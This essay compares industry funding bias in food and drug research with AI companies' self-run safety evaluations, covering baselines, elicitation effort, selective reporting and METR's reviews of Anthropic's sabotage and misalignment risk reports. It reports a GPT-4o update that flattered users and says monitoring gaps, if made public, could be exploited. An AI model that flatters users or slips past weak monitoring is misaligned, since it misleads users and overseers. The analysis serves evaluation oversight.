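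A comparison across whole journals at first seems to show a gap nearly as large as the one for meat. In *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*, Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues (2020) examined 1,461 articles published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018 and found food industry involvement in 196. They compared these with 196 randomly chosen articles with no declared involvement from the same journals. The findings favoured the industry in 55.6% of the articles with involvement and 9.7% of the others.

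But 117 of the articles without industry involvement had no bearing on the industry's interests, compared with 50 of those with it. If you leave these out, 75% of the articles with industry involvement were favourable, compared with 24% of the rest, and the gap shrinks from nearly six to one to about three to one. Unfavourable findings were about equally common in the full groups, at 6 to 7%, but among the relevant articles they made up 9% of those with industry involvement and 15% of the rest. Much of the original gap therefore reflects what the articles were about. Sacks made a similar point in Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*, saying that industry was "skewing the research agenda to things that matter to the food industry".

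The main attempt to pool the earlier evidence found an even weaker association. In *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016) combined eight reports covering 340 studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely as others to have favourable conclusions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant because the confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.72, just includes 1. The researchers wrote that the findings "suggest but do not establish" a link.

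The figure of 1.31 is a risk ratio, and the comparable figure for meat is about 7, not 16.4. Both risk ratios can be right, because the highest possible ratio depends on how many independent studies are favourable. If 65% of them are, industry-funded studies can be at most about 1.5 times as likely to be favourable, because that would take them to 100%. Every review funded by the sweetener industry was favourable, but the risk ratio was only 1.52 because 15 of the 23 reviews without industry funding were favourable too. Only 10% of independent meat studies favour meat, so the ratio for meat can be much higher.

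The best-measured comparison comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable results on whether the treatment worked (interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions (interval 1.19 to 1.51).

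The figure of 1.34 for medicine is almost the same as the 1.31 for food. Only the medical figure is statistically significant, probably because it draws on 29 papers and the food figure on eight. The food estimate is compatible with an effect as large as the one in medicine and only just compatible with no effect, so Chartres and colleagues didn't show that food research has no funding effect. Lundh and colleagues graded the medical evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

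Drug trials provide much less evidence about how sponsorship affects the reporting of harms, which are the closest medical equivalent of what an AI safety evaluation looks for. Only four papers compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms, and the confidence interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to be useful. Food research adds a little evidence, because one report in the pooled analysis found that studies sponsored by the food industry reported significantly smaller harmful effects of soft drinks on calorie intake and body weight. Anyone who argues from drug trials to AI safety evaluations is mostly relying on evidence about whether treatments work.

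Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, produced the smallest estimate. Rao studied whole grains because people already think of them as healthy. Five online workers read each abstract and rated what it reported about health as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). After adjusting for the grain, the year and the topic, Rao found that industry-funded abstracts were 0.083 points more positive. Rao reported this as 4.1% of the two-point scale, then lowered the estimate to 3.2% in the published version.

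That percentage is a share of the rating scale's length, so it can't be compared directly with any of the ratios above. Rao also counted each rating simply as positive or not, and by that measure industry funding raised the chance of a positive rating by about seven percentage points. The equivalent gap for meat is 64 points.

Results varied a lot by grain. Industry-funded abstracts on corn, rice and wheat were 8% to 9.5% more positive. For oats, the grain with the largest share of industry funding, the difference was close to zero. Simple averages for oats showed a gap, but it almost vanished in the main analysis, which treats abstracts unrelated to health separately. As with the ten journals, part of the apparent funding effect seems to have come from counting papers unrelated to health.

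*A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* (Gkiouras, Choleva and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,127 studies from three nutrition journals and found that industry-funded studies were no more likely than others to have a statistically significant main finding. Studies with no funding had significant findings more often than industry-funded ones did. These results offer limited reassurance about funding bias, because a significant finding can be unfavorable to the funder. For example, a trial showing that bacon significantly raises blood pressure would count as positive here, even if a bacon producer had funded it.

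### Whether the money causes the pattern

Richard Laming, a spokesman for the British Soft Drinks Association, raised an obvious objection to the drinks study. In a reply to The BMJ's *Influential nutritional research often funded by industry, study finds* (2007), he pointed out that the researchers had mentioned but not tested the possibility that industry funds the research most likely to help it. They therefore had no grounds for preferring the explanation that funding determines the outcome. He was right about this gap, and researchers have only partly filled it since.

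Companies choose which questions to fund. The nutrition researcher Marion Nestle (2023) reports that food trade associations often write to her offering money for research "to demonstrate the benefits of our product". Scientists also choose which questions to propose to companies. David Klurfeld, of the US Department of Agriculture, told Womack that nobody sends Coca-Cola a proposal hypothesizing that its product kills people.

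Some of the mismatch has an even more innocent explanation. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, noticed that five of the articles in the drinks study were about outbreaks of food poisoning. Industry had funded none of them, since nobody had asked it to, but they strengthened the link between independent funding and unfavourable conclusions. They may well have inflated the overall odds ratio, but they can't explain the gap of 0% to 37% among interventional studies, because investigating an outbreak isn't an intervention.

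Choice of question can't fully explain the link between funding and conclusions. The sugary drink reviews all addressed one question and the sweetener reviews all addressed another, yet their conclusions still tended to favor their funders. Rao tested this explanation directly and found that industry was no more likely to work on topics where independent research was positive. The gap between industry and independent papers also remained when Rao compared papers on the same topic. But Rao defined a topic by a single keyword, and two papers that share the keyword "dietary fiber" may address quite different questions.

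This explanation remains possible for meat. Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for study design and quality but not for the disease or the kind of meat, so they could have been comparing a trial of lean beef and muscle mass with a study of bacon and bowel cancer. They also didn't adjust for country, although American researchers led 62% of the studies with industry ties and only 14% of the others. Differences like these could explain some of the gap, perhaps a large part of it.

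A food company can pay for trials of only its most wholesome products. If most of the pattern in food research came from this choice of products, it would be a poor guide to AI, because an AI company that is about to release a model has to evaluate that model, however dangerous it looks, although it can still choose the tests.

Picking sympathetic researchers, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection", would carry over much more directly to AI safety evaluations. It could produce the perfect split in the sweetener reviews if the sugar industry simply hired people who already distrusted sweeteners.

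Rao made the best attempt to rule this out, by comparing papers that the same author had written on the same topic with and without industry money. If companies were merely funding researchers who were already optimistic, those researchers should be just as positive when publicly funded. The industry-funded abstracts were 3.6% more positive, close to the main estimate, but with so few papers the difference could easily have been chance. For corn, rice and wheat alone, the difference was 12% and statistically significant. This second result is somewhat suspect because Rao had already seen that these three grains accounted for most of the overall effect. The same author may also take a company's money for the project most likely to please it. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that funding matters beyond the choice of researchers.

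Drug research provides a clearer test. Mandrioli and colleagues cite a finding that when companies ran trials comparing one statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another, the results tended to favour the sponsor's statin. If company A's trials show that its drug is better than company B's, and company B's trials show the reverse, the two companies can't both have picked the better drug, so choice of product is unlikely to explain the pattern. The finding doesn't establish whether the sponsors influenced the researchers, chose friendly ones, designed the trials to suit themselves or held back unfavourable results.

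Of the possible explanations, the studies come closest to ruling out poor methods. Five of the reports that Chartres and colleagues examined had compared the quality of industry-sponsored and other studies, and none found a link between sponsorship and quality. Mandrioli and colleagues judged most reviews to be at high risk of bias, regardless of who had paid for them. Rao found that industry-funded papers received slightly more citations and were more likely to mention randomised designs. The meat studies with industry ties scored lower for quality, at 61% against 80%, but more of them were experiments, which generally scored badly. Once Teimouri and colleagues accounted for this, the quality score had almost no relation to the conclusion.

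Defenders of industry funding find this reassuring. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, an article about the stigma attached to commercial collaboration, argues that, short of fraud, any corrupting influence on a study should be apparent from its protocol, design and analysis. On that view, if the checklists find no problem, there may be none. But a checklist typically asks whether a team randomised its participants or kept track of those who dropped out, and a trial can score full marks on those questions even if it compares beef with a less healthy food.

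A more telling result in the medical evidence is Lundh and colleagues' finding that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies were less likely to agree with their results (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Picking good drugs would give a company good results and good conclusions, but it wouldn't make the conclusions disagree with the results. The finding comes from only six papers, but it is hard to explain without spin.

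Coders' opinions of the funders could also affect which conclusions they classify as favourable. In the studies of drinks, meat and sugary drink reviews, those opinions can't have produced the gap, because the coders didn't know about the industry ties when they classified the conclusions. Sacks and colleagues couldn't hide the ties from their coders, because they judged each paper against the interests of the particular company involved.

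Hiding the funder doesn't affect how researchers define the categories. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues grouped reviews that found the evidence insufficient with those that found no link. That choice is defensible because a soda company under attack benefits when a reviewer calls for more research, but an honest reviewer with weak evidence would write the same thing. In the meat study, a trial counted as favourable if it found no harm where people expected some. Different definitions would change the size of these gaps, but they seem unlikely to erase one as large as 75% to 10%.

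The remaining possibility is that the independent researchers are the biased ones. Greg Miller, of the National Dairy Council, told Womack that government agencies and activist groups also fund research in line with their interests. Lesser and colleagues had already argued that scientists' pet theories and political opinions tend to cancel out, because some scientists build careers by promoting a theory and others by refuting it, while financial interest always pushes in the same direction. They cite a study of clinical trials in which authors' financial interests were associated with biased conclusions but their other competing interests were not.

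This is a reasonable argument as long as a field contains enough people who disagree. It is weaker if most nutrition researchers, journals and funding bodies share a view about, say, red meat. None of these comparisons can show which case applies, because a gap between two groups doesn't show which one is biased. Rao openly treats the non-industry rating as unbiased by definition.

Finding out which side is wrong requires better evidence on the underlying question, and some exists for sugary drinks. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues point out that the two largest and best trials in children both supported a link with weight gain, as did a new meta-analysis. That suggests the reviews with industry ties were too favorable to the drinks, whatever their authors' motives. Teimouri and colleagues show that researchers with and without industry funding reach very different conclusions about meat, but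 they offer no similar check to show how much each group contributes to the difference.

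## How a funder can shape a study, in food research and in AI evaluation

Industry-funded studies tend to use much the same methods as other studies, so Bero (2018), in *Influences on evidence*, infers that the gap between them more likely comes from how researchers frame their questions or which findings they report.

*The Cycle of Bias in Health Research* (Odierna, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) gives a framework for looking for such influence at five stages of research: the question, the population studied, the method, the conduct of the study, and publication. The framework was written for workshops that taught patients, other members of the public and health workers to read studies critically. It doesn't measure how often influence occurs at any stage.

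Most of the evidence from food research on these stages comes from emails, contracts and company archives. These documents can show what a sponsor did far better than a statistical comparison. But they are public for only a few companies, which may have behaved worse than the rest.

### The question

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) describes a study of food industry research projects, drawn from lists that Coca-Cola and Mars had published on their websites. About 40% of the resulting papers dealt with physical activity and about 10% with highly processed food. Coca-Cola had funded nearly all the exercise papers. Of the 24 papers that Mars had funded, 23 were about nutrients, mostly from its centre for research on cocoa. Each company funded research on a question that suited it, Coca-Cola on what besides its drinks makes people gain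 weight and Mars on what health benefits chocolate might have.

Coca-Cola's list was a poor sample of the research the company funded. Laura Schmidt, a health policy professor, said at a workshop that the company had reported only about 5% of its studies (National Academies, *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research*, 2023). But Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler started from published papers instead of the list and found a similar emphasis (*Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, 2018). More than half of the 389 Coca-Cola-funded articles they analysed were mainly about energy balance, physical activity, diabetes or obesity.

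Emails suggest this was deliberate. In *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*, Wood, Ruskin and Sacks (2020) examined messages between a Coca-Cola vice-president and prominent public health figures. The company had discussed with its sponsored researchers which topics they should present at the 2012 and 2014 congresses. Wood and his co-authors concluded that Coca-Cola was trying to shift the blame for obesity from its drinks to inactivity and individual choice.

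This works even if every exercise paper is correct. A health minister who asks for the evidence on obesity will still receive more research on exercise than on soft drinks.

An AI company chooses its questions when it decides which risks to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would deal with persuasion through other policies. Later that month it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that none of its pre-release tests had specifically tracked this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its existing tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

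This looks more like an oversight than a strategy, and the flattery embarrassed OpenAI as soon as the public encountered it. Allegations about Meta more closely resemble Coca-Cola's emails. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual reality headsets. The employees also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

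An AI company can leave a question out, as a food company can. But it has less freedom to decide which risks a safety evaluation should cover, because others have started to list them, which nobody did for Coca-Cola. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, commit to assessing four specified kinds of risk. One is harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped.

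### The population studied

The food archives contain less about the choice of subjects, and the best-documented case involves rats. In the 1960s the Sugar Research Foundation, an American industry body, paid for a review of diet and heart disease which concluded that animal studies had little value for judging sugar's effect on the heart. In 1968 the foundation nevertheless launched its own animal study, Project 259. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) reconstructed the project from the foundation's internal papers in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*.

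The foundation consulted a professor at the University of Birmingham and chose germ-free rats, which live in sealed isolators and have no gut bacteria. The choice was reasonable, because scientists of the time thought that comparing such rats with ordinary ones was a good way to learn how diet, bacteria and blood fats interact. But the foundation's double standard looks bad, because it had paid for a review that told doctors to discount animal evidence and then used animals in its own research.

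In AI evaluation, the equivalent choice is which version of the model to test. A helpful-only version answers dangerous requests that the commercial version refuses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests to the commercial version may leave evaluators with too few results for sound statistics.

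In April 2025, Meta submitted a different version of a model for testing from the one it released, although the test was a popularity ranking and not a safety evaluation. When it released its Llama 4 models, it advertised a high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public couldn't download. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower.

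As in food research, an AI company can influence a study through the choice of test subjects, and it has more control over them. Someone running a diet trial can only recruit unusually healthy volunteers, whereas an AI company can train a new model with whatever traits it wants.

A funder can also use its influence over a study to make the test harsher. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even this version did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger level. This result is more reassuring than a low score from a model that refuses to answer, though OpenAI's own staff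 did the training and a determined attacker might do it better.

### The method

The 1967 heart disease review shows how a sponsor can influence the way researchers weigh evidence. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, found that the Sugar Research Foundation had set the review's objective, contributed articles for it to cover, and received drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review without disclosing the foundation's funding or role. The review blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar.

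Historians disagree about how much this mattered. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer used archives and oral history to argue that there was no "smoking gun" and little evidence of a sugar conspiracy. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied that these critics had relied on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

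The archive shows that the foundation was closely involved, but it is much harder to show that the reviewers would otherwise have written something different. One of them, Mark Hegsted, had run a trial that found no difference between the effects of sugar and starch on cholesterol, although earlier trials by others had found one. He may well have believed what he wrote. In that case the foundation influenced the review mainly by picking him, which is the kind of selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe.

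Research can also favour a company by requiring weaker evidence for benefits than for harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues noticed that Meta had used a lenient statistical cut-off, p < 0.1, in a study of whether its platform improved well-being. Later studies of possible harm around the 2020 American election, on which Meta collaborated with academics, used stricter rules that corrected for the number of questions asked. In one of them, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and the equivalent figure was 0.076 afterwards, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. It would have been significant under the cut-off from the well-being study. The stricter rule is good practice, and different teams may have chosen the two rules without considering the company's interests. But anyone who compares the two findings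 without checking the cut-offs will get too favourable a view of the platform.

The tobacco industry went further and helped to design the test used on its products. Akl and Khamis report that American regulators developed their machine test for tar and nicotine with significant input from the industry. Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, argued that the test underestimated what smokers got from ventilated cigarettes by as much as 80%. Ajeya Cotra similarly worries that training may teach an AI model to do well on tests of its behaviour without making it safer.

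#### Compared with what?

The result of an uplift study depends on the *baseline*, the performance without the model. Drug companies have long known that a convenient baseline helps them. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons could show that a competitor's drug was better.

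In AI evaluation, a model looks safer when the control group scores well without it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had a version of Claude without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable if this ratio was 2.8 or less. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5%. Each average had a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance differences in who joined the control group could easily have decided whether the ratio exceeded the threshold. The choice of students or trained biologists for that group could have done the same.

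Anthropic said it couldn't rule out the higher level of danger and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company could have used the same numbers to announce that its model had passed.

For hacking, the baseline may be another piece of software. A model that finds eight of ten flaws in a program would look alarming next to a beginner who finds one, but much less so next to a free scanning tool that finds seven. Either comparison could be right, depending on whether the likely attackers know about the scanner.

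#### Who grades

In a good diet trial, the technician who measures cholesterol doesn't know which participants ate the cereal being tested. A similar safeguard is hard to arrange when employees are asked whether a model could do a colleague's job. By early 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. According to the model's system card, none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

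Five of the 16 had at first given answers that made the model look dangerous. Some of these answers conflicted with the same people's other responses, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more doubtful on reflection. Following up odd answers is sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for describing the process. But a company that queries only the alarming answers will correct only the mistakes that make its model look dangerous. Anthropic should have questioned a few of the reassuring respondents in the same way.

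AI evaluation closely resembles food research at this stage, because researchers in both fields can choose comparisons and standards that each look reasonable on their own. AI evaluators probably have more discretion, since nutrition researchers at least agree on how to measure cholesterol.

### The conduct of the study

A sponsor can agree to a good method and still influence the study after it begins. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *"Always read the small print"*, used freedom of information requests to obtain five research agreements between Coca-Cola and public institutions in the United States and Canada. The company could review work before publication and had various powers over the data and the release of results. Some agreements let it end the research early without giving a reason. A university team that has hired staff for three years will think about such a clause when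 early results look bad for the sponsor.

The contracts allowed Coca-Cola to interfere with research, but Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails that it had used these powers to suppress a study. They also found that researchers could sometimes negotiate restrictive clauses away.

Sponsors of drug research are often directly involved in it. Bero told the National Academies workshop that, in a sample of 200 industry-funded trials, the sponsor took part in the design of 92%, the data analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%. By contrast, Teimouri and colleagues found that researchers declared an active role for the sponsor in design or analysis in only three of the 63 industry-funded meat studies. Some researchers may not have declared the sponsor's role. But if meat trade associations really do leave researchers alone, sponsors' interference during the work can't explain much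 of the very large gap in the meat studies, and the choice of questions and researchers becomes a more important explanation.

When an AI company tests its own model, the sponsor and the researcher are the same organisation, so there is no contract to read. The company's main freedom during the work is in choosing how to elicit the model's abilities. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 8%. If the team allows ten attempts and counts the task as done when any of them works, the rate rises to about 57%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.92^10, or 43%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones only partly are. The 57% figure better represents an attacker who can retry at leisure.

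Better prompts, better tools and extra training can raise the score further, but they take staff time. A company has an obvious reason to keep working when a model does badly on a test that customers care about, but a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is welcome, so someone has to insist on spending another week trying to raise it. This seems to me the most likely way for honest staff to produce a biased safety evaluation, because nobody has to decide to mislead anyone.

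Outside evaluators face the same problem with less time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Other evaluators have had more than 20 working days. Most can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues would like some evaluators to be able to inspect the model's internal activity or train it further, because this can uncover abilities that questioning alone misses. They add that with more time and access, evaluators can also correct false alarms by rerunning surprising tests and fixing their own mistakes.

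A short deadline therefore works rather like Coca-Cola's termination clause. An AI company doesn't need to object to a finding if the evaluators run out of time before they reach it. But AI companies also have other reasons to hurry. A rival's release date can shorten an evaluation by two weeks even if everyone at the company hopes the evaluators will find every problem.

### What gets published

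Project 259 was never published. W.F.R. Pover, who led it in Birmingham, found in early experiments that the urine of rats on a sugar diet contained less of a substance that inhibits a certain enzyme. Other scientists had linked high levels of that enzyme to bladder cancer. In August 1970 he told the foundation, by then renamed the International Sugar Research Foundation, that triglycerides, a type of blood fat, had fallen sharply in germ-free rats fed sugar. He wrote that if the rats' triglycerides rose once they had acquired gut bacteria, this would prove that bacteria played a part in sugar's effect.

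The foundation had supported the project for 27 months but declined to pay for the 12 more weeks needed to finish it. Its vice-president for research told industry executives that the project's value was "nil". Kearns and colleagues found no published results from the project.

Kearns and colleagues think that the foundation stopped paying because it disliked where the results were heading. That is plausible, particularly as American regulators had removed the artificial sweeteners called cyclamates from their list of safe ingredients in 1969, on evidence of bladder tumours in rats. But the project was running well over its original 15 months, after delays in getting equipment. They accept that nobody knows why Pover didn't publish, and that he may have failed to find other money or finished with results that no journal wanted. The project's evidence on cancer was also thin, since it concerned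 an enzyme and not tumours.

Drug research provides firmer evidence of selective publication because American companies have to submit their trials to a regulator. Bero and her colleagues compared what companies had submitted for 33 new drugs with what later appeared in journals. The papers left out 41 main outcomes that the companies had reported to the regulator, none of which favoured the drug. They also included 15 outcomes, all favouring the drug, that the regulator had never received.

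Nobody can yet do the same for AI, because there is no complete file of a company's safety tests to compare with the system card. Readers can sometimes see that a whole card is missing, as when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Omissions from a published card are much harder to notice, such as a test that the company abandoned halfway, or nine earlier versions of the model that did worse than the one described.

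#### The lowest of ten scores

Suppose a company has trained ten versions of a model, and each would behave harmfully in 20% of all the situations a test might include. The company tests each version on about 180 of them. Luck affects which situations come up and how the model responds, so the scores vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about two-thirds of them will fall between 17% and 23%.

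If the company tests one version, the score is as likely to be too high as too low. If it tests all ten and releases the one with the lowest score, that score is probably too low. The lowest of ten independent scores from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. Here that is 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points. The company will therefore report, on average, a harmful behaviour rate of about 15.4% for a model whose real rate is 20%, without altering any result or misreporting any number in the system card.

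The error grows with the number of versions, though more and more slowly. It averages 1.7 points for two versions, 3.5 for five and 5.6 for 20. Readers could correct for it only if they knew how many versions the company had tried.

In practice the versions would differ, so picking the best-scoring one would bring some real improvement. If their true rates also varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would on average be about 3.3 points safer than a typical version, but its reported score would still overstate its safety by another 3.3 points. The error is smaller if all the versions face the same 180 situations, because a set that happens to be easy then helps every version equally. The company can easily correct the error by choosing a version with one set of situations, testing it again on a fresh set, and reporting the second score.

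*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented something very close to this on the LMArena leaderboard, where a few companies had been able to test many private versions of their models and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4. The paper concerns capability rankings, not safety, and it doesn't show that any company has selected its safety scores this way. Companies may well be more tempted to do so with capability rankings, since a high ranking brings customers. But choosing the best of several scores inflates the result on any noisy test, and a company that tries out several versions before release for good engineering reasons can inflate its safety score by accident.

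Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a Facebook paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several accounts at once. They write that hate speech had been a problem on the platform since its early days, but that they had seen no published Facebook study of a failed intervention. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this was the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work.

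Food research and AI evaluation are almost completely alike at this stage, because a company in either field can mislead people by running many tests in private and publishing only some of them.

### Who can repeat the test

The two fields differ more in what happens after publication. Repeating an eight-week food trial takes money, volunteers and most of a year, whereas outsiders can start testing an AI model the day it is released. Within about a week, they exposed the gap between the version of Meta's model on a leaderboard and the public version, and ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery even faster. A company that slants a claim about a released model's behaviour therefore risks being caught quickly, which the Sugar Research Foundation never did. This is a good reason to expect less bias in AI evaluations than in food research, at least for claims that outsiders can check.

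The check works best when the company publishes the model's weights, because outsiders can then remove the safeguards and do their own elicitation. With other models, they face the same limits as any customer. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators need lasting access to the same version of a model to repeat a result, and companies often update or withdraw versions. A retest after release comes too late to prevent harm from the release itself.

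Outsiders can't retest some claims. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outsiders can attack the safeguards on a public model and sometimes break them, but they can't learn from this how often the company's monitoring misses a dangerous user, or how its staff respond to an alarm.

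## Whether AI companies' own safety evaluations are rosier than outside ones

Nobody seems to have studied AI safety evaluations the way Lesser and colleagues studied research on drinks. That would mean collecting company and outside reports on comparable models, classifying their conclusions without knowing who wrote them, and comparing the two groups. Instead, there are a few cases in which a company and an outsider judged the same model or the same claim. In the best documented of these, METR usually agreed with Anthropic about the size of a risk but thought the company's evidence for it was weak.

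### What researchers have counted instead

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines how company funding relates to citations in AI research. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and uses the acknowledgements to identify their funders. Of the industry-funded papers published between 2018 and 2022, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to cite recent work.

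The researchers didn't classify what any paper concluded, so their figures can't show whether company money makes conclusions more favourable. If it does, the figures suggest that many people will read the biased papers. The data also end in 2022 and cover conference papers, not the system cards that companies publish on their own websites.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) comes closer by examining who marks the answers. How safe a medical AI system appeared depended on the marker, including whether the marker was a model from the same provider. This matters because AI companies often use language models to mark their own tests. But marking is only one step in an evaluation, and the study has its own conflict of interest. Afrasyab founded the company that paid for it, was one of the three human raters, and openly makes no claim to be independent of the funder.

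Other work argues that a gap exists but doesn't measure it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes self-evaluation as "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", because companies design their tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch. Its supporting figures include attacks on AI products already in use and the small share of firms that monitor such products properly. These figures are good reasons to keep testing after release, but they don't show that outsiders do better before release, since an outside team would have missed the same later attacks.

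### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low or very low. These reviews come closest to a fair comparison, because both organisations judged the same claim about the same models, and METR could usually see some of the company's private evidence.

The series began with a practice run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without redactions and agreed with the conclusion (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, METR was also broadly satisfied with a report on the risk of sabotage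 by Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although it wanted more analysis (METR, 2026).

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own test results. It said it "would likely disagree" if it had only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This was probably a mistake, but it made the model look safer, and one answer matters more in a small survey.

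By August, Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then reviewed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

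Anthropic and METR disagreed much as two engineers might when both expect a bridge to stand. One engineer is satisfied with the last inspection, while the other thinks it was poor but knows that no heavy lorries use the road yet. Both would rate the risk as low, but they would disagree about what to do before the heavy lorries arrive. The lorries here stand for more capable AI models, and models are becoming more capable quickly.

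Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that the company left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave these out, because details of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. Even so, people who read only the public version will have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

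Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. It is therefore hard to argue that the company censored the review, though the veto may still have led the researchers to soften their wording.

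#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest difference in wording between the public and private versions is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company told the public in August that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

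METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions are true of 1.97, which is only 1.5% below 2, a smaller difference than anyone can measure in the speed of research. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast, but they had no way of knowing how close the estimate was.

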